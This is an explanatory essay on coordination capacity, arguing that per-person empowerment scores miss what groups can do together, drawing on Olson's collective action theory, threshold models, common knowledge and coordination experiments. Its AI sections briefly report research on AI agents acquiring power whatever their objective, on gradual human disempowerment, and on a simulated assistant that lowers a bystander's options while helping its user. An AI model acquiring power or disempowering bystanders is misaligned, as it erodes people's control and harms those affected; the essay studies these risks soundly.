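# Coordination capacity: the power of people acting together and what individual empowerment measures miss

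## Individual empowerment measures and the power of people acting together

Coordination capacity is a group's ability to carry out a joint action if its members want the result enough. Strikes, boycotts, election results and the removal of rulers all depend on it, because hardly anyone can bring them about alone. Economists and political scientists have studied it for decades. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, where researchers have proposed numerical measures of human power, some as goals for AI systems and others as ways to detect a loss of human influence. Most of these measures score each person separately and then combine the scores, so the total may not reflect a change in what people can do together.

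Suppose ten workers have the same employer, each can strike or work, and wages rise if at least seven strike. If nobody is striking and one worker walks out, wages stay the same. If all ten are striking and one returns to work, the nine remaining strikers are still enough to secure the raise. No single worker's choice affects wages in either situation.

AI researchers most often use empowerment for this purpose, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into future states of the world. A worker has 0 bits of empowerment if their choice cannot affect wages, and 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, if their choice decides whether wages rise. Adding up the ten scores at each level of support gives the following totals.

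| Workers on strike | Wages | Whose single choice decides the outcome | Sum of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | unchanged | nobody's | 0 bits |
| 6 | unchanged | each of the 4 still at work | 4 bits |
| 7 | higher | each of the 7 strikers | 7 bits |
| 8 to 10 | higher | nobody's | 0 bits |

The workers' total individual empowerment is zero before they gain what they wanted, peaks at seven strikers, when the strike is most fragile, and returns to zero once support is solid. Workers who organize quietly and all walk out on the same morning never go through a stage with six or seven strikers.

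### What empowerment measures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 in *Empowerment*. They wanted a general way to measure how well placed an agent is, without having to redesign the measure for every task. Goods as different as sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and money in a bank account all give their owners more options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introductory survey also titled *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

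The formal definition comes from information theory, where a channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver. Here the sender's signal is the agent's action *A*, and the received signal is the later state *S* that the agent perceives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference is the information the action carries about the outcome. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent might choose among its actions, so the score describes what the agent could do, not what it will do.

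When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach, as Salge and colleagues show. Someone in a room with four doors, each opening onto a different street, has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors open onto the same street, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and if all four do, it falls to 0. Empowerment is lower when results are uncertain. A two-way switch that always works gives its user 1 bit, while one that does the opposite of what she chose 11 percent of the time gives her only about half a bit.

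Measured empowerment depends heavily on which outcomes count as distinct. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a book's page with the left or right hand. The result is the same if only the open page counts, but differs if the feel of the moving hand counts too. To settle this, they count whatever the agent itself perceives. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit in the mathematics with a "sensor" that selects which components of the future state enter the calculation.

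The strike scores above are based only on wages, which might explain the zeros. If the outcome also includes where each worker spends the day, every worker has 1 bit, because she can bring about two distinguishable outcomes whatever the others do: being on the picket line or being at her bench. The total rises to 10 bits, but it is the same however many workers strike, whether none, seven or all ten.

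The other assumption behind the zeros, which is harder to dismiss, is that the behaviour of the other nine workers is a fixed and known part of the tenth worker's surroundings in each row of the table. Salge and colleagues distinguish empowerment in a particular state of the world from its average over many states, weighted by likelihood. If there is a chance that exactly six of her colleagues will be out, the tenth worker's average score is above zero, and it rises and falls with that chance. Anything that changes how the nine behave could therefore change her score.

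### Why AI researchers want a number for human power

Individual empowerment can serve as an objective for AI assistants. An assistant normally has to guess what its user wants, and it can guess wrong. One that tries to increase the user's empowerment doesn't have to guess, because having more reachable outcomes is useful for most purposes. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to a programming assistant. Code that a language model can easily predict carries little information about where the program is going, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the program could go several ways. The training required only text that people had already written, with no ratings. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time and accepted its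 suggestions 31 percent more often. The study was small, but it shows that the objective can work outside toy problems. The objective covers only one programmer at a time and leaves out the rest of the team.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study how helping one person affects others nearby. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated grid worlds, with boxes that could block anyone's path and that the assistant could move. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one trained to help the user lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The rate was highest for an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

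In a preliminary test of a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of the two people's scores. Of the 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the others, but it left the user somewhat worse off. They call the sum "joint empowerment", but it is a per-person sum, meaning a total of human power computed from separate individual scores by plain addition or a weighted formula. It does not measure what the two people could do by acting together. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a weighted version for whole populations. The grid worlds give reasonable support for using such totals, because the totals include losses that one person suffers for another's benefit.

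The other use is to measure how much power AI agents and people have. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give two reasons to do this. The first is that AI agents tend to acquire power whatever their final objective, and nobody can recognize when this is happening without some way to measure power. The second is that people may hand over control in many small steps, none of them alarming, so somebody has to keep track of how much they retain.

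The second worry is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people's labour and cooperation, and that this need shrinks as AI takes over the work. They list strikes and boycotts among the ways people deliberately steer an economy, and voting among the explicit controls that AI could weaken. They also warn that states with AI-enhanced influence over culture might make it harder for citizens to coordinate. Much of the best-known case for measuring human power is therefore about power that people exercise together.

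Kulveit and colleagues suggest society-wide indicators of disempowerment, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A LessWrong post, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposals of this kind cannot separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Because privacy limits confined them to single transcripts, they describe the result as concerning one axis of individual empowerment. Single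 transcripts may not show a loss of collective power, such as a tenants' association falling apart because its members have stopped talking to each other.

At least one proposal measures groups rather than individuals. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, recommends that organizations and governments track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time. A decisive coalition is any set of people or other agents that can settle the matter at hand by acting together.

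### Power held alone, through others and only together

In *Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguishes three ways people exercise influence. Individually, they act on what they can control themselves. By proxy, they get someone with the means or the knowledge to act for them. Collectively, they pool what they have and act together. A worker who wants better pay can look for another job (individual agency), ask a labour inspector to enforce a minimum wage (proxy agency), or strike with her colleagues (collective agency).

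An individual empowerment score can capture a worker's ability to search for a job. It can also capture the ability to bring in an inspector, provided the model of the world includes how the inspector responds. If a complaint reliably brings an inspection and silence brings none, complaining is an action with a distinct outcome. But the workers' individual scores all miss their power to strike. While the others are at work, none of the ten workers can raise wages by acting alone, yet they can have higher wages tomorrow if all ten stay at home.

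Whether the ten can use it depends on their coordination cost, which is what it takes to turn people with a shared aim into people acting together. They have to find one another, agree on a demand, trust each other to hold out, notice who does not, and bear the risk of reprisal. If the raise is worth $2,000 a year to each worker, and each puts the trouble and danger of organizing at $3,000, there will be no strike. Then a union sets up a strike fund and a secret ballot, and the cost falls to $500. A strike is now worth everyone's while, although some may still prefer to free ride by staying at work and collecting the raise anyway. Coordination capacity has gone up, but nobody has struck yet. As long as the calculation assumes the other nine will be at work tomorrow, each worker's empowerment over wages is still 0 bits.

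Employers have coordination costs as well. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models the cost of each link between people inside a firm as

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*),

where *c*₀ is the cost without AI agents, *K* the amount of AI the firm has, *γ* the rate at which AI compresses the cost, and *f* a floor that AI cannot remove. With *c*₀ = 10 and *f* = 2, enough AI to make *γK* equal 3 brings the cost down to 4, and no amount brings it below 2. The formula is about managers running a firm, and their costs can fall while those of the workforce stay put or rise.

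"Coordination capacity" has a different meaning in information theory. *Coordination Capacity* (2009) uses it for the patterns of joint behaviour that the nodes of a network can achieve at a given rate of communication. For example, if one node is randomly assigned one of three tasks and a second node must take a different one, the second needs a little over 0.58 bits of communication per assignment. The calculation covers only communication, so it leaves out trust and the fear of being fired.

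### The thesis in a strong and a weak form

The strike suggests a general claim about per-person sums. The strong version is that no per-person sum can reflect a change in coordination capacity, and the weak version is that the sums in use do not reflect such changes reliably.

The strong form covers every possible formula and every model of how people behave, so a single counterexample would defeat it. In one possible counterexample, the workers come to trust one of their number so much that all ten will walk out if she calls a strike and none will if she does not. Her choice now affects wages, so she has 1 bit of empowerment, and the sum has risen from 0 to 1 because the group became better organized. A defender of the strong form can reply that the sum would have risen by the same amount if the employer had let one foreman set everyone's pay, so the increase reflects one person's power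 over the rest. The defender can also point to a case without a leader, in which the ten decide by secret ballot, strike if at least seven vote for it, and all favour a strike. No single vote can then change the outcome, so the sum is zero again even though the group is just as capable.

The weak form has to be supported differently, by examining what particular measures assume about other people's behaviour and how their totals change when organizing becomes easier or harder. For example, a total might rise from 0 to 7 bits and then fall back to 0 as a strike gathers support. That total responds to joint action, but someone who saw only the number could not tell whether the movement was winning or collapsing.

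If the strong form is true, an AI system meant to protect human power has to score groups as well as individuals. Individual scores may be enough if only the weak form is true, provided the system has better models of how people respond to one another.

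## Olson's account of why groups with a shared interest often do not act

A group can fail to get something that every member wants, even when it is worth far more to them than the money and effort needed to get it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organize to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree completely about what they want and how to get it. Many social scientists of the time had assumed that they would, much as one person pursues a private interest.

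Olson started from competitive markets. Wheat farmers may all earn more if they all grow less, because the price rises. But a farmer who cuts back alone sells less wheat at practically the same price, so nobody cuts back. The farmers meet the same problem if they want a lobby to win price supports from the government. Each would have to give up time and money, but would get the higher price whether or not he had helped. Governments face this problem too, so they all tax. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism and the obvious usefulness of law and order.

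### When one member pays for everyone

The farmers' higher price is a collective good, meaning that once anyone in the group has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. A raise that covers a whole workforce is also a collective good for the workers. Something can be a collective good for one group but not another. A parade is one for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who need a ticket for the stands.

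Suppose the good is worth V_g to the whole group and costs C to provide. Member i gains V_i, so her share of the total gain is F_i = V_i / V_g. She has a reason to pay the entire cost herself whenever she gains more than she spends:

V_i > C, or, dividing both sides by V_g, F_i > C / V_g.

If a good brings a group $1,000 and costs $100, C / V_g is 0.1, so any member who gets more than a tenth of the $1,000 has a reason to provide the good alone. A member with a 20 percent share gets $200 for her $100, a net gain of $100 even if nobody else contributes. If 1,000 people share the $1,000 equally, each gets $1, and anyone who paid for the good alone would lose $99. The group would still have a net gain of $900 if each member paid 10 cents, but each would do better still if the others paid and she did not.

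Even a member who is willing to pay usually provides too little of the shared good. Suppose the group can buy the good in units that cost $100 each, and each unit is worth less than the one before.

| Unit | Gain to the group | Gain to the member with a 20 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $200 |
| Second | $700 | $140 |
| Third | $400 | $80 |
| Fourth | $200 | $40 |
| Fifth | $80 | $16 |

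The group would do best with four units. The member with the 20 percent share stops at two, because the third would cost her $100 and bring her $80. If hers is the largest share, nobody else will buy the third unit either, and the group misses another $400 in net gain. She spends $200 and gets $340, while the others spend nothing and get $1,360. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it helps explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of alliances such as NATO.

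A member who pays the whole cost of the good stops buying it before the group's net gain is largest. If T is the amount of the good, her net gain, F_i V_g − C, is largest where F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT, while the group's is largest where dV_g/dT = dC/dT. With F_i at 0.2, she stops when one more dollar of spending would still bring the group five. The remedy is to divide the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as the benefit. She would then pay $20 for her $80 from the third unit, and everyone would want to go on to the fourth. Olson illustrates the lack of such an arrangement with a farm tenant who buys all the fertilizer but keeps only half the crop. The tenant stops buying once an extra dollar's worth adds less than two dollars to the harvest.

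### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain from providing the good even if she had to pay for all of it. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for people to notice who is contributing. If twenty people share the $1,000 equally, each gains $50, so nobody will pay the $100 cost alone, but any three of them could split the cost and each come out ahead. It is uncertain whether they will, because a member may pay for fear that the others will stop paying if she doesn't, or she may refuse in the hope that they will pay without her.

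In a latent group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts if she gives nothing. The thousand people with $1 each at stake are a latent group. Olson chose the word "latent" because such a group has a capacity for action that it cannot use without an added incentive. Size alone does not determine a group's type, since a group of 1,000 is privileged if one member has a fifth of the gain.

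Large groups also have to spend more on organizing. To profit from spending the $100, the contributors must together receive more than a tenth of the gain, which takes 3 people out of the twenty but 101 out of the thousand. Suppose coordination, which may include setting up and staffing an organization, costs $5 for each person who joins. Three people would then spend $115 to gain $150. The larger group cannot profit however many join, because each recruit adds $5 to the cost and only $1 to the contributors' gain. Olson allows that organizing may cost less per person as a group grows, but the total still rises, and the group has to spend a good part of it before it gets anything.

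### Selective incentives

Olson argues that large unions and lobbies exist because they offer selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. The collective good, by contrast, goes to everyone. Examples of selective incentives include the state's penalties for not paying taxes, compulsory union membership, and the services a professional body provides to its members.

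Olson cites evidence that workers supported unions but seldom went to their meetings. In one study of union locals, often fewer than 5 percent of members attended. Yet after a 1947 US law required a secret ballot before a union could make membership compulsory, unions won 97 percent of the ballots over the next four years. Low attendance alone would prove little, since meetings can be dull. But members of one machinists' district reported that attendance had collapsed after the union stopped fining absentees, and only 29 percent were satisfied with turnout. Olson saw no inconsistency, because each worker wanted a strong union and full meetings but could get the benefits while staying at home.

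The American Medical Association relied more on rewards. It helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89 percent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Olson concluded that the association's political power was a by-product of services that doctors would have paid for anyway.

An organization has to reward everyone who cooperates, but it has to punish only those who do not. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), the sociologist Pamela Oliver shows that rewards work well for motivating a few people and tend to push a movement towards smaller, more elite actions. Punishments are better for getting everyone to take part, but they can cause hostility that disrupts cooperation.

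Friends can also reward and punish each other with approval or snubs. Olson thought this social pressure worked mainly where people meet face to face, so a large group could use it only if it were a federation of small groups. He also claimed that generosity makes no difference in a large group, because a rational altruist would not make a sacrifice with no perceptible effect, like trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This claim is too strong, because an altruist who cared equally about all 1,000 people in the example would spend $100 to bring them $1,000.

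Someone also has to pay for the incentives before the group has any money. In a 1971 appendix, Olson suggested that political entrepreneurs do this, organizing large groups because the possible gains are big enough for them to keep a share. Many fail, and those who succeed mostly do so by finding a new selective incentive.

### Equal resources and unequal power

Small groups with concentrated interests have an advantage that does not depend on how rich or able their members are. Suppose everyone has the same savings and one vote, and a tariff would bring ten producers $100 each and cost 10,000 consumers 20 cents each. The tariff passes if someone spends $90 lobbying for it and no one spends $90 lobbying against it. Any producer would gain by paying for the lobbying, so one does. No consumer will spend $90 to save 20 cents. The tariff passes, although consumers lose $2,000 in total and producers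 gain only $1,000.

Measuring individual empowerment over the tariff reverses the ranking of the two groups. Once a producer has paid for the lobbying, any single consumer could block the tariff by spending $90, so each consumer has 1 bit and their scores add up to 10,000 bits. The producer who paid has 1 bit, because the tariff would fail without her, and the other nine have none. These scores correctly describe what each person could do, but they are a poor guide to which group will get its way. If the consumers could split the $90, blocking the tariff would cost each of them less than a cent. They fail to act because they have no way to share the cost, rather than because they choose not to use their power, and the sum of individual scores does not show this.

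Olson used the small-group advantage to explain why business was so well represented in Washington. In an official index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. Most industries had few firms, and so did their associations. In metal products, 153 of 421 trade associations had fewer than 20 members. Wealth could also explain much of this. A better test is to compare single industries with business as a whole, which is a large latent group made up of the same firms. Single industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare. The comparison supports Olson's account but is not decisive, because business also faced stronger opponents, including organized labour, on the broad questions. Consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers had urgent common interests but, by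 Olson's account, no effective lobby of their own.

### Objections to the size argument

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argue that larger groups are less likely to act only when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), they give the example of a university department whose members share computer terminals. If half of them want to work at any one time, ten people need five terminals and a hundred people need fifty. In the department of ten, a $500 terminal raises the buyer's own chance of being able to work by a tenth, so she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy one. In the department of a hundred, it raises her chance by a hundredth, so she would have to value full access at more than $50,000.

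Much of what political groups want can benefit more people without leaving less for each. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Olson's condition allows for such cases, because F_i > C / V_g is equivalent to V_i > C, and neither V_i nor C has to change when more people join. His argument works for the thousand people above because they divide a fixed $1,000. If newcomers brought additional gains and took nothing from anyone, the member who gets $200 would still pay $100 however many others benefited.

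A larger group is then more likely to include somebody who will pay. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one computer user in a hundred has the interest and the money to connect a site to an international network. The chance that a site with *n* users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent with 10 users, 63 percent with 100 and nearly 100 percent with 1,000. A larger group may even need fewer contributors. If everyone will give $5 towards a $125 software package, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the average is $5 but some will give much more, it takes 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira call these few contributors the critical mass. They sometimes provide the good for everybody and sometimes pay the start-up costs that bring the others in.

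Olson had considered a case of this kind in a footnote and dismissed it as trivial in practice. That is hard to reconcile with another of his footnotes, which says that most of the goods in the book can serve extra people at little extra cost. His better reply is that each newcomer who benefits raises the amount that would be best for the group, but the original provider has no reason to buy more, so the shortfall grows. Oliver and Marwell agree that collective action will generally not happen if everyone's interest or resources are equally small, so both sides expect much the same from the thousand people with $1 each at stake. They disagree about how common such groups are, and Oliver and Marwell make a good case that uneven stakes and social ties matter more than the number of members.

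The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged a different part of the argument, the need for outside coercion. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she documented communities that had managed shared pastures, water and fisheries for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no one could send more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, and a local official fined those who broke the rule. A fine is a selective incentive, which fits Olson's theory. But rules and monitoring are themselves collective goods, and the villagers supplied them without a state forcing them to. The village was small enough for people to watch each other. Some Spanish irrigation systems in the book served thousands of farms, partly by organizing in layers, much like Olson's federations. Ostrom's cases show that groups can create their own selective incentives, but not how often groups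 succeed, since she was looking mainly for arrangements that had lasted.

Gunnar Trumbull argues in *Strength in Numbers* that groups with diffuse interests often win. David Bollier relays four of his reasons in Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013). The public trusts these scattered groups more because they seem less self-interested. People act for ideology as well as money. Scattered groups can also ally with concentrated ones, as when consumers and exporters both oppose trade barriers. Finally, officials may take up a cause before anyone has mobilized for it, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he started a federal pension scheme before retirees thought of themselves as a group.

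The pension case shows that people can get what they want without any coordination capacity. In Bandura's terms this is proxy agency, and it depends on officials continuing to care about the group. Olson similarly accepted in his 1971 appendix that politicians who want votes may serve consumers or farm labourers who have no organization, but he argued that the special-interest laws democracies pass show how much organization still matters. Trumbull's points about ideology and alliances are harder to fit into Olson's theory, because they concern how diffuse groups come to act.

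The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Gisela Sin argued in 2003 that communication technology weakens the link between a group's size and its failure to act. Two of Olson's reasons for that link depend on communication. Large groups are expensive to organize partly because reaching and bargaining with so many people takes work, and contributions go unnoticed partly because nobody can keep track of them. If messaging cuts the cost of organizing the thousand people from $5 to 50 cents a head, any set of more than 200 can gain more than it spends, whereas at $5 no number could. Small groups, including firms that want to coordinate their prices, can use the same tools, but they had less need of them.

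Even when communication is cheaper, people still have a reason to free ride. If 300 people join, the total cost is $250 and each pays about 83 cents for a gain of $1, but any one of them could drop out and expect the other 299 to carry on. There is also an assurance problem, because if only 150 join, they spend $175 for a total gain of $150. Someone willing to pay her share may therefore stay out because she doubts that enough others will join.

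## Expectations, communication and common knowledge in joint action

Groups can also fail when nobody wants to free ride, because each person is waiting to be sure that the others will join. In the smallest version of this assurance problem, two people each choose, without talking first, whether to join a shared effort or stay out. The table shows one person's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

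| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| She joins | $0.90 | −$0.30 |
| She stays out | $0.30 | $0.30 |

The economist Roberto Weber used these amounts in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), an experiment that also offered five choices between joining and staying out. If both people join, one who dropped out would earn 30 cents instead of 90. If both stay out, one who joined alone would lose 30 cents instead of earning 30. Both outcomes are stable because neither person gains by changing her choice alone, although both prefer the outcome in which they join. In Olson's free-rider problem, by contrast, a member does better by dropping out even when everyone else contributes.

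Joining is the better bet if the chance *p* that the other person joins is high enough:

0.90*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*) > 0.30, which means *p* > 1/2.

Now suppose there are twelve people and the effort succeeds only if all of them join. Each person still needs a better than even chance of success to join. If the others decide independently, she must now be about 94 percent sure that each of them will join. If she is only 90 percent sure of each, the chance that all eleven join is 31 percent, and she should stay out. Mild doubts about one another can therefore stop a large group from acting even when all its members want the same thing.

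### Thresholds and chain reactions

Some people need more assurance than others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described each person by a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. A teacher without tenure, for example, probably has a higher threshold for striking than one with tenure, because she has more to lose if few others strike.

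Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. Newspapers would probably describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

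In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. *F*(1%) is 2 percent in the first crowd, so the riot grows, but it is 1 percent in the second, so the riot stops there.

Evenly spaced thresholds are unusual, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly all 100 do if it is just above. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds. About half of those crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because of who happened to turn up.

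These are thought experiments, and real crowds are less orderly. When Granovetter simulated people who paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the full riot usually shrank, most often to a single rioter. The exact tipping points are therefore not predictions. The more reliable lesson is that a group's average willingness to act can be a poor guide to whether it will act.

Individual empowerment is a poor guide too, even if the calculation includes how people react to each other. Suppose the outcome of interest is whether at least half the crowd riots. In the first crowd, the 50 people with thresholds from 0 to 49 have 1 bit each, because if any one of them refuses to join, fewer than 50 people riot. In the second crowd, any of the 99 bystanders could set off all the rest by joining the first rioter, so each of them has 1 bit. The total is therefore nearly twice as high in the second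 crowd, at 99 bits instead of 50, even though only one person riots there and everyone riots in the first.

### Common knowledge and public events

The second crowd has two people with a threshold of 2. If they stepped forward together, each would have two others beside her, and everyone else would follow in turn. But each has to be confident that the other will step forward, and the other's confidence depends on hers.

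Private messages do not fully solve this problem. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, the psychologists De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) describe two army divisions that will win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. A general who sends a message proposing an attack at dawn doesn't know whether it arrived. A reply would tell him, but then the other general doesn't know whether the reply arrived. However many messages they exchange, the last sender is unsure whether his arrived. The generals lack common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two people who agree on a time face to face have it at once.

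The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public events matter because they create common knowledge. His examples include presidential inaugurations, political rallies and the Super Bowl (New York Times, *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, 2002). People at a rally hear the speech and see how many others are hearing it.

In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe describes a field experiment in Mexico that supports the argument. A soap opera influenced villagers when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, and it seemed to work only when each listener knew that others had heard it too. The content alone does not easily explain this result, although listeners at a meeting could also discuss the programme with each other.

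Nobody can think through an endless chain of "I know that you know that I know", so people must have some shortcut. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people treat an openly shared event as a sign that the whole chain holds. Participants read stories in which two people either saw an event together or learned of it separately. When the two saw it together, 63 percent of participants judged that a chain of any length was justified, compared with 23 percent when one learned of it without the other's knowledge. In earlier studies reviewed in the paper, people imagining a joint hunt were more willing to take part after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages.

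Joint action does not require common knowledge in the strict sense. In the two-person game above, a confidence of just over one half is enough. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) argues that ordinary groups never reach strict common knowledge and rely on rules of thumb. In a group of three, for example, one member might just tell the other two that she is willing and find out whether they are. Public events are still valuable because they raise everyone's confidence at the same time.

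### Hidden preferences

People may misjudge each other because they hide what they want. Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification. Those who come to dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and their silence makes it look even weaker. A government that seems secure can then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Some people speak out, which makes it safer for others to do the same, as in Granovetter's crowd.

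The same thing can happen at work. Suppose each of the ten workers would strike if she expected six others to, but all ten have told their supervisor that they are content. Each sees nine colleagues who seem content, so she stays at work. A secret ballot with a public count would help because everyone would learn the total without having to reveal her own vote.

Kuran's account explains why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. It is harder to use for prediction, because observers cannot see people's private preferences or thresholds in advance and can fit almost any sudden uprising to the theory afterwards. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer personally for it, which gives them a reason to stop once it seems safe.

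Rulers have a reason to stop people from sharing their opinions publicly. According to *Steven Pinker the problem with common knowledge*, an article about the psychologist's ideas, repressive regimes care less about what individuals know than about whether it becomes common knowledge.

### Experiments on group size

The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested the assurance problem in the laboratory. Each player picked an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In Weber's version, where every payoff is 40 cents lower than in the original, a player earns

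$0.20 + $0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − $0.10 × (own choice).

Each player earns 90 cents if all choose an effort level of 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1. Each extra unit of effort costs a player 10 cents and returns 20 cents only if it raises the group's lowest choice.

Twelve of 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber combined these results with later experiments on similar games, and the table shows the fifth-round results.

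| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Free riding cannot explain these failures, because a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 earns most by choosing 7 herself.

Weber asked whether a large group could succeed if it started small. In five control sessions, 12 students played together from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students began and the rest joined later, usually one at a time. Newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everybody knew that they had. Three of these groups still had a lowest choice of 7 when they reached 12 people, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds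 at that size. The other four ended at 1. In three further sessions, the newcomers had not seen the earlier results, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

Slow growth therefore helps, but not reliably, and the statistical evidence is modest if each group counts as one observation. Growing slowly may go against people's instincts. When Weber let four participants manage a group's growth, all four expanded too fast at first, and two recovered by starting again more slowly. Large groups can also succeed when people choose whom to work with. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), people could leave or merge groups, and larger groups had more to gain. Most communities ended up with large groups making full effort.

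Group size has a less consistent effect in social dilemmas, where individuals do gain by free riding. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) held the main payoffs constant as they added players. Cooperation fell, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what others would do. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* compared groups of 4, 20 and 40, with more temptation to free ride in larger groups. Groups of 20 cooperated less than groups of 4, but groups of 40 did not.

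### Communication, promises and punishment

Talking greatly increases cooperation in social dilemmas, even when nobody can enforce a promise. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talks cooperates more than about 84 percent of people in groups that don't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 35 years of experiments also found that communication significantly increased cooperation. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a much larger review, compared nine features and found that communication and sanctions had the strongest effects.

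Even the larger groups in such experiments are small by political standards. Weber notes that large groups struggle with the minimum-effort game even when they can communicate.

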